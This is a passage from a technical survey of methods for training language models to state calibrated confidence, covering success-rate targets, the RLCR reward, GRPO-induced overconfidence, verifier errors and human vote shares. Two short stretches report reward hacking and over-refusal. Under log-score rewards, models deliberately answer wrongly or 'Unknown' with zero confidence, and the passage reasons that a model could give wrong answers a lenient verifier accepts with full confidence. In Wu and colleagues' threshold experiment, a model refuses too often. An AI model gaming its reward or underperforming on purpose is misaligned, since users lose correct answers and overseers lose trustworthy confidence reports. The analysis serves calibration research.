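An exploratory rerun with all 2,000 questions gave the result described earlier, an AUROC of 0.774 with almost every confidence at 5% or 95%. The ECE was about 0.18. A model trained on the same targets shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practicing the format alone. But a linear classifier applied to Gemma's internal states before this training had scored 0.805, so the written confidence still left out some of what the model's internal states contained.

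Accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the filtered run, which had none. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the model had also begun to format its answers differently, and Cacioli could not isolate the cause. The positive result needs replication because it comes from one small model, one random seed and an unplanned analysis. The failure of the filtered run is easier to generalize, since a model can't learn when to state low confidence from data with almost no low targets.

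### How precise is a rate from ten samples?

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its success rate over K independent samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.7 and ten samples, that is 0.145. The model will get exactly seven right 27% of the time, five or fewer right 15% of the time, and nine or ten right another 15%. A success rate of zero doesn't prove that the model can't answer the question, since at p = 0.2 all ten samples are wrong 11% of the time.

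These errors matter less in training than they seem to, because they average out over many questions. Among questions that look alike to the model, the variance of the targets has two parts:

Var(T | x) = Var(p | x) + E[p(1 − p) | x]/K

The first part comes from real differences between questions that the model can't tell apart, so taking more samples per question does not reduce it. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering half of these questions correctly and a 10% chance on the rest. The variance is 0.250 with one sample per question, 0.169 with ten and 0.162 with fifty. Going from ten samples to fifty barely helps, while using five times as many questions would cut the variance of the learned average to a fifth.

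The extra samples also take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues needed about 147 GPU-hours to collect 50 answers per question and about 32 to collect 10. With 10, their trained model still reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.18. Larger samples are most useful when labeled questions are scarce.

Sampling error adds to the measured error when confidence is evaluated against success rates. Li, Shung and Stadie measure the squared difference between confidence and the success rate over ten samples. Even a model whose confidence exactly matched its true success probability p would have an expected score of p(1 − p)/10, which is 0.025 at p = 0.5. Their trained models scored between 0.08 and 0.14, so sampling error could account for a noticeable part of the remaining error.

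### Confidence before and after the answer

A question's success rate is the same for every attempt, so it is a natural target for confidence stated before the model starts to answer. Models that haven't been trained to forecast their success are poor at it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success.

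Once the model has an answer, its reasoning is also evidence of whether that answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which 196 people have caught the flu after two rounds of infection. A model put its chance of success at 80%, then set up the wrong equation and got a solution that was not a whole number, though the problem required one. It guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 30%. The success rate on the problem would be the wrong target for the second estimate, because the model's reasoning showed that this attempt had gone badly.

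CALIBER trains both confidences in one response. The model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times. One reward compares the first confidence with the share of the 32 attempts that were right, and another compares the second confidence with the outcome label of that attempt. Each reward falls as the squared distance between the two values grows. Separate rewards for right answers and correct formatting keep the model from improving its calibration by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

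Finlay and colleagues report their main results for the second confidence. On new mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER and 0.059 with the best single-confidence method. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were 0.022 and 0.023, but the single-confidence method gave nearly every answer the same confidence and had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER.

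They then swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the swap made little difference to the smaller model but raised the larger one's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. On three sets of non-mathematics questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons. This supports matching the target to the information available to the model, though part of the gap for the larger model may come from the training schedule. The swapped runs used the success-rate target for their first 400 steps, while the larger CALIBER model used it for only 100.

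The first confidence, the one trained on success rates, did much worse in the larger model. These are its average confidences before and after reasoning:

| Test questions | Accuracy | Before: right answers | Before: wrong answers | After: right answers | After: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
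| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The model's first confidence, given before reasoning, was about 90% on everything, including questions it got wrong 95% of the time. The training method may be more responsible for this than the target. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, and all 32 attempts share one success rate. If their first confidences are also similar, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little. Finlay and colleagues therefore began by training the first confidence without the second, for 400 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. The smaller model's first confidence did vary, averaging 79% for right answers and 63% for wrong ones on mathematics. On SimpleQA it still averaged about 37%, although the model's accuracy was 5%.

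### Unfamiliar questions

Using success rates as targets assumes that future questions will resemble the labeled ones. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training one head on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task of predicting the last word of a passage. Neither head saw GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here are the results for the largest model:

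| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The arithmetic results show that ranking can transfer without calibration. The head trained on trivia separated easy sums from hard ones very well, yet its Brier score was almost five times that of the head trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head gave everything low confidence. More varied training helped even on GSM8K, but the result there was overconfidence instead of underconfidence.

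Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models rely on to predict their own accuracy on unfamiliar questions. They trained ten small models to make these predictions for multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested them on topics absent from training. The target was the exact probability that the model gave to the correct option, so it had no sampling error.

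On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, the correlation between the two was 0.99. On medical specialties it had not seen in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one option, right or wrong. The model reliably chose a wrong answer to many of these medical questions, but its predictions never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing among four options. Across all the models, the predictions shifted further from accuracy toward consistency as questions got further from the training data.

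Training on success rates can therefore correct confidence in wrong answers that a model gives every time, but only on questions like those in the answer key. On distant questions, the trained confidence behaves much like agreement and misses the same mistakes. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief in the same way as a true one, which would leave it no internal sign of the error. They tested only small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

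Questions can also be unfamiliar because information is missing. Li, Shung and Stadie measured a model's success rates on the same questions with different pieces of evidence. Some questions needed three facts in sequence, each in its own paragraph. When the model had only the first two, it was right 6% of the time, but its confidence before training was 71%. Training on many combinations of evidence lowered its confidence to 16%. A version trained only on questions with complete evidence did worse on every measure.

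### Faulty keys and changing models

A model trained on success rates learns the chance that its answer matches the answer key. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong at random, the model should state 97% even when its answer is certain to be right. Errors do more damage when they have something in common, such as outdated facts, because the model can then learn to state low confidence in its correct answers to all questions of that kind. Grading can also introduce errors. Kadavath and colleagues checked trivia answers by comparing strings of text, which can reject a right answer in unexpected wording.

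Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had to correct for benchmark errors in a sample of only 100 TriviaQA questions. After the corrections, the two models they tested had made nine and eight mistakes. If a model makes nine real mistakes and three of its right answers are marked wrong because of errors in the key, a quarter of its 12 apparent mistakes are actually right answers.

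Like agreement, success rates depend on the sampling temperature and can go out of date. Cacioli sampled at temperature 0.7 but tested the most likely answers. This mismatch did little harm only because most of the rates were 0 or 100%.

Training can make target confidences out of date because it changes the model they describe. Cacioli's targets described the model before training lowered its accuracy on trivia. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) warns that success rates from an old snapshot soon stop matching a model whose reasoning is improving, so it recomputes them from the current model's answers during training. CALIBER does the same with its 32 attempts per problem. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) refreshes its targets every round for the same reason, but its targets are the model's own token probabilities and need no answer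 key.

Developers can instead keep the answers fixed, which requires less sampling. Lin and colleagues scored GPT-3's original answers throughout, and Yax and colleagues added parameters used only to predict confidence. The targets then remain valid, and developers have to repeat the sampling only if they update the answering model.

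## Rewarding stated confidence with single right-or-wrong outcomes

Measuring a model's success rate takes many attempts per question, and the rate goes out of date as the model improves. Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without a target number. The model answers a question and states a confidence, and its reward depends on that confidence and on whether that one answer was right. The outcome always comes from the current model, so it doesn't go out of date.

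### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If c is the confidence and z is the outcome label, the reward is

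z − (c − z)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses 0.04.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The first term then averages p, and the second averages p(1 − p) + (c − p)², the expected squared error derived earlier. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, a model that states its confidence honestly still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

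Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. Suppose the calibration term were the log score, which is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and the model's best answer had a 10% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 10%, it earns 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9, or about −0.23, on average. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%, it earns 0. Under RLCR, the first choice earns 0.01 on average and the second earns 0, so trying is still better. A larger bonus for right answers can't completely fix this problem with the log score. Because the score is unbounded, a deliberately wrong answer will still earn more on average when the chance of being right is small enough.

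Models do learn to exploit this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lost the evidence they needed. These are the resulting accuracies:

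| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Counting the squared error twice makes the expected reward for an attempt with honestly stated confidence negative whenever the chance of being correct is below 50%. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. This explains why the relative loss is greatest on the hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Rewarding calibration alone did so on every dataset. Reducing the weight of the log score to about a fifth brought accuracy back to normal.

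The RLCR reward also measures how useful a model's stated confidence is to someone deciding whether to accept its answers. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t, and then gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that this user's score, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with a range of thresholds, from adventurous (low t) to cautious (high t).

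Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from this idea after a more direct method failed. That method put the threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model for answering or declining accordingly. The model's refusals barely depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

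### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 32 attempts per question. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They also compared RLCR with a classifier, a separate model of the same size trained to predict whether answers from a model trained only for correctness were right.

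| Training data and method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: the same with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
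| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: the same with a classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for training that rewarded only correct answers. A model that always stated its average accuracy, 62%, would have scored 0.24, so learning that average could account for most of the improvement. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

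On other datasets, from trivia to graduate-level science, RLCR had the lowest ECE of the methods in the table. But an average gap of 0.21 or 0.25 between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a user to trust the stated confidences. Damani and colleagues also ran a check that needs no answer key. They asked the model the same question several times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

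The reward accounts for more of the improvement than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### The same score without reinforcement learning

ConfTuner uses the squared-error score directly as its training loss. Li and colleagues had a model answer 2,000 HotpotQA questions once each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. Because the answer is already fixed when the loss is computed, the model can't reduce the loss by answering badly, so the loss doesn't need a bonus for right answers.

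Average ECE across HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. SaySelf, which uses agreement as its target, reduced it only to 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34 for the same models, even though it used 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions. The methods also differ in their losses, but the result fits the earlier argument that a noisy target with the right average can work better than a precise one with the wrong average.

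Training the confidence still changed the answers somewhat, because both depend on the same parameters. The Llama model's accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.04 to 0.23.

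### Confidences the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model states. If the model almost never states a low confidence, training has few chances to reward one, even when it would have earned more. Wang and colleagues prove that this slows learning, because the size of the training update for each possible confidence is proportional to how often the model already states it. The three open models they studied rarely stated a confidence below 50%.

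Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 30% in the other. The expected reward for stating 30% is 0.65², or about 0.42, higher than for stating 95%, but the push toward 30% is only about 0.0004 because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 250 times as large. Sampling makes this worse, since a confidence stated once in 1,000 attempts appears in only about 3% of groups of 32. ConfTuner avoids the sampling problem because its loss covers every permitted confidence, but its push toward rare values is just as small.

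Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Its average ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.145 on mathematics benchmarks and from 0.469 to 0.312 on general reasoning and factual questions. But its confidences stayed bunched at a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Their CalibSFT method, which fine-tunes the model on a wide spread of confidences before RLCR, reduced average ECE to 0.086 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.182 on the general reasoning and factual questions.

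In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward barely changed Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence, which stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps on trivia, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they show that the method can fail to change confidence, but not how often this happens.

A high average confidence at the start of training does not always prevent learning. Damani and colleagues' model started with 40% accuracy and an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, which implies an average confidence of around 93%, yet RLCR reduced its ECE to 0.03. Whether the model states lower confidences often enough for the reward to reinforce them probably matters more.

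### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division causes overconfidence about chance events.

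Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a model's predictions are 68% and half are 72%. All the predictions in a group face the same outcome. With squared error, 72% scores 0.024 higher than 68% if the event happens and 0.056 lower if it doesn't. These differences cancel when weighted by their probabilities (0.7 × 0.024 = 0.3 × 0.056), so the model stays at 70% on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the two differences the same size. The higher prediction then scores better 70% of the time and worse by the same amount 30% of the time, so training raises the model's confidence until it reaches the maximum allowed. The same would happen if the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome.

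Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 types of event. Standard GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% if the true probability was below one half and to 99% if it was above. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the group's standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B, using a log score, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy was nearly the same. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated predictions.

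The problem is most serious for forecasting, where every response to a prompt shares one outcome. The same arithmetic applies to a factual question when all the attempts give the same answer, because they are then all right or all wrong. Damani and colleagues removed the division from RLCR, and Tan, Lin and colleagues also removed it in their experiments.

### Does rewarding calibration cost accuracy?

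*The Illusion of Certainty*, from Salesforce's AI research group, describes a severe "capability tax" on methods like RLCR. On this account, models become too conservative and reason less accurately in order to avoid penalties. Wang and colleagues found no such cost. These are the accuracies from the two papers:

| Source | Model and test | Right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B, science questions | 74.5% | 65.8% |
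| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, general questions | 43.9% | 44.0% |

Other experiments are closer to Wang and colleagues' result. Damani and colleagues' model lost less than one point on the kind of question it was trained on. Across four datasets, the 3-billion-parameter model that Tan, Lin and colleagues trained with the same reward stayed within about two points of training on right answers only.

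The proof that RLCR rewards accuracy covers only the best possible behavior, so RLCR could still slow a model's learning. At confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, while under the ordinary reward it is always 1. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore has much less incentive to get better at them. At zero confidence it has none, because right and wrong answers both earn zero.

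Another possible cause is that RLCR applies a single reward, combining correctness and calibration, to every token in the response, as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes. Good reasoning can therefore get less credit because a badly chosen confidence follows it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Its method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for calibration. The paper reports that DCPO is as accurate as ordinary GRPO. However, separating the rewards did not improve accuracy in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, where DCPO scored 64.7% and RLCR 65.3%.

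The Salesforce results are hard to dismiss because accuracy fell for both models on both tasks. But the other experiments show that RLCR doesn't always reduce accuracy. The two papers used different training tasks and algorithms, so we can't tell from their figures which difference explains the conflicting results. Developers can check whether RLCR lowers accuracy by training a second model with the ordinary reward and comparing the two. They should look at hard questions separately, because the incentive is weakest there.

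### What the verifier accepts

All of these methods depend on a verifier, which is the program, answer key or model that decides whether an answer is right. As with success rates, the model learns the probability that the verifier will accept its answer. Suppose a lenient verifier accepts every right answer and also 20% of the wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right is then accepted with probability p + 0.2(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the model learns to state 92%, which is nearly correct, but at p = 0.1 it learns to state 28%. The error is largest for the answers most likely to be wrong, where a warning matters most. A test with the same verifier would not reveal the error, because the stated confidences would match the rate of acceptance.

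Reinforcement learning can make this much worse, because the model can change its answers to ones the verifier accepts. Suppose it finds a kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. Giving that answer with 100% confidence earns the full reward of 1, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36 on average. The model then learns to give the wrong answer with full confidence. ConfTuner's loss doesn't reward the model for changing its answers, so a lenient judge mainly inflates the model's confidence.

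A strict verifier causes the opposite error: it can teach too little confidence by rejecting correct answers that are worded differently. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which carries this risk. They used a Llama model to judge answers on several of the other datasets, so some of RLCR's calibration error on those datasets may come from the change of grader. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

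That choice makes the outcomes more reliable but narrows what they cover. A model trained on numerical answers gets no direct feedback on its confidence in a proof, a medical explanation or a piece of advice. The verifier must also have a rule for questions that can't be answered from the information given. If the necessary paragraphs are missing, "not enough information" may be the most useful response, but it is marked wrong if the answer key contains only the original answer. The model then learns to guess and state a low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open whether the model should do that or say with full confidence that the information is insufficient.

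## Human annotators: vote shares and preference ratings

Developers usually ask people to judge questions that a program can't check, such as whether a comment is rude or whether one sentence follows from another. When several annotators label the same item, the fraction who choose a label is its vote share, and a training procedure can use that fraction as the confidence target. If 31 out of 51 people say that a blurry photograph shows a cat, the target for "cat" is 0.61. Each annotator only picks a label, whereas each person in a crowd forecast estimates a probability. The method therefore assumes that disagreement among annotators measures uncertainty about the item.

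Annotators also shape a model's confidence without giving any numbers. Chatbot developers ask annotators which of two responses is better and reward the model for the kind annotators prefer, which is often the kind that sounds sure.

### Training on 51 opinions per image

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Each test image got about 51 votes from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

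They trained eight kinds of image network, once on the vote shares and once on the official labels, and tested them on progressively less familiar images. In the least familiar set, ImageNet-Far, the categories were defined more loosely, so that a zebra, for example, counted as a horse. Cross-entropy here compares the networks' probabilities with the official labels, and lower is better.

| Test images | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Cross-entropy, official labels | Cross-entropy, vote shares |
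|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

A network that gave every category 10% would have a cross-entropy of 2.3. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on official labels did worse than that because they were very confident when they were wrong. Training on vote shares made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

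To test whether any softening of the labels would have had this effect, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and fine-tuned them on several kinds of target. For one network, VGG, cross-entropy against the votes on held-out images was 0.54 with official labels, 0.42 with the average vote shares of each category (the same target for every cat) and 0.34 with each image's own vote shares. Drawing one vote at random each time the network saw an image worked about as well, at 0.35, as the conditional-mean result predicts.

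Against the official labels of the same images, however, the network trained on vote shares had a cross-entropy of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the network trained on official labels. On these images, training on votes mainly helped the network predict how people would label them. It did help the network predict the official labels of a newly collected set of similar images, where cross-entropy fell from 0.62 to 0.49.

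Peterson and colleagues also tested adversarial images, in which an attacker changes the pixels slightly to mislead the network. After a one-step attack, accuracy averaged 21% for the networks fine-tuned on official labels and 25% for those fine-tuned on vote shares, with vote shares improving accuracy in five of the eight networks. Vote shares also halved average cross-entropy, from 5.7 to 2.8, but a uniform guess would score 2.3, so most of the networks were still confidently wrong. When the attack took many small steps, cross-entropy rose more slowly in the networks trained on vote shares, but their accuracy still fell to 1%, compared with 0% for the others.

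### Ambiguous items and hard questions

Suppose 100 people read that a man is playing the guitar on a street corner, and 60 of them think it follows that he is a street musician. No further fact about the sentence would show which group is right. The 60/40 split is itself the fact about how readers understand the sentence, and a model that outputs 60% describes it correctly.

Suppose we ask the same people when the Suez Canal opened, and 60 say 1859, the year digging began, while 40 say 1869. The vote shares are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the probabilities that these answers are right are 0 and 1. A model that learned the vote share would have an excess Brier score of 0.36 on either answer. Here the annotators disagree because some of them don't know the date, and the model may be more accurate than they are.

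CIFAR-10's photographs fall between these cases. A photograph of a real cat or dog may have too few pixels to show which it is. Even then, a label's vote share may not equal its probability. If the pixels made "cat" 70% likely, and every annotator saw this and chose the likelier label, they would all vote "cat".

A biopsy can usually show whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, even when dermatologists disagree about a photograph of it. Because of that disagreement, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts skin lesions among the inputs with no single right label. The dermatologists' votes describe how hard the photograph is to read, which is different from the chance of cancer that a patient wants to know.

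For questions that have a right answer, vote shares are more often too low than too high as estimates of the chance that the majority label is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with reference answers in 39 sets of human annotations. The average ECE was 0.12, and the majority label was right more often than its vote share implied. Such a gap would be expected if annotators make independent mistakes. If each of 51 people has a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of the votes go to the right label, but the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

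Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd of annotators grows, its vote shares become calibrated only if its average accuracy approaches 100%. The proof assumes that, for a given right answer, annotators err independently. A popular misconception breaks that assumption and gives a wrong answer a high vote share. No single rescaling can correct both this error and too low a vote share for a right answer, because the first requires lowering the confidence and the second requires raising it.

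An item's vote share contains no information about the model. Annotators never see the model's answers, so a network that recognizes every ship has the same targets as one that often mistakes ships for trucks. A trained network's confidence still reflects some of its own uncertainty, because it learns the average target for images it can't tell apart. If half of those are cats that everyone calls cats and half are dogs that everyone calls dogs, it learns 50% for "cat". It also learns 50% for an image that divides people evenly between the two. A user can't tell from the number which case applies, even though a better network would reduce the uncertainty only in the first, by separating the cats from the dogs.

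### What counts as right when people disagree?

Researchers usually treat the majority label as correct and measure calibration against it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes no sense for ambiguous items. They imagine an oracle that always states the exact vote shares. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower than that wherever people disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts the whole difference as error, so the oracle would get a perfect score only if it reported 100% confidence even on items that divide people.

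Baan and colleagues showed this on ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers selected pairs of texts on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new votes on each pair. On one part of the dataset, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, although it chose the majority label only 74% of the time.

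One proposal is to compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares item by item. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's predictions by one constant, cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items matched almost perfectly than before.

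A model can also get a perfect ECE by ignoring disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item whose majority label has 60% of the votes. A model that predicts this label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but as a measure of annotator agreement its confidence is 40 percentage points too high. They conclude that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities.

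Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the ECE. Instead of using the majority label, they draw a label at random from the annotators' votes, repeat this 100 times and average the results. The oracle passes this test, because a label with 60% of the votes comes up in about 60% of the draws. They also show that training on majority labels can make a model worse by this measure. In an artificial task, annotators split 70/30 over one of three clusters of points. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels cut the ordinary ECE from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against random annotators from 0.063 to 0.096. However, this version of the ECE compares the model's confidence with a different quantity, how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the model.

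Singer and colleagues consider a vote share miscalibrated when it is lower than the majority's accuracy, while Baan and colleagues attribute the gap to a fault in the calibration measure. The first view is right when the reference answer is a fact that the annotators were trying to find, because a low vote share for that fact is an error. The second is right when the reference is only the most popular reading, since the vote share is then the more informative number.

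### Real votes against a free substitute

Collecting 100 votes per item is expensive. Label smoothing is a free alternative that takes the majority label and spreads a fixed fraction of the probability, α, evenly over all the labels. With three labels and α = 0.3, the majority label always gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) compared the two by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a small language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and testing it on 467 others. The table gives two measures of fit to the votes. KL divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match the vote shares exactly, and it increases the more they differ. The entropy correlation is high if the model spreads its probability more widely on items where people disagree more.

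| Training target | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | ECE against majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.49 | 0.036 |
| Smoothed label, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.48 | 0.077 |
| Smoothed label, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.45 | 0.201 |
| Vote shares from 100 people | 0.136 | 0.64 | 0.098 |

Smoothing achieves more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without extra annotation. But it doesn't improve the entropy correlation, because it gives every item the same uncertainty, so the model can't learn from it which items are ambiguous. Heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) had a lower KL divergence than real votes on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167), but a much higher one on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). In the last column, the model that fits the votes worst has the best ECE, which illustrates Baan and colleagues' point.

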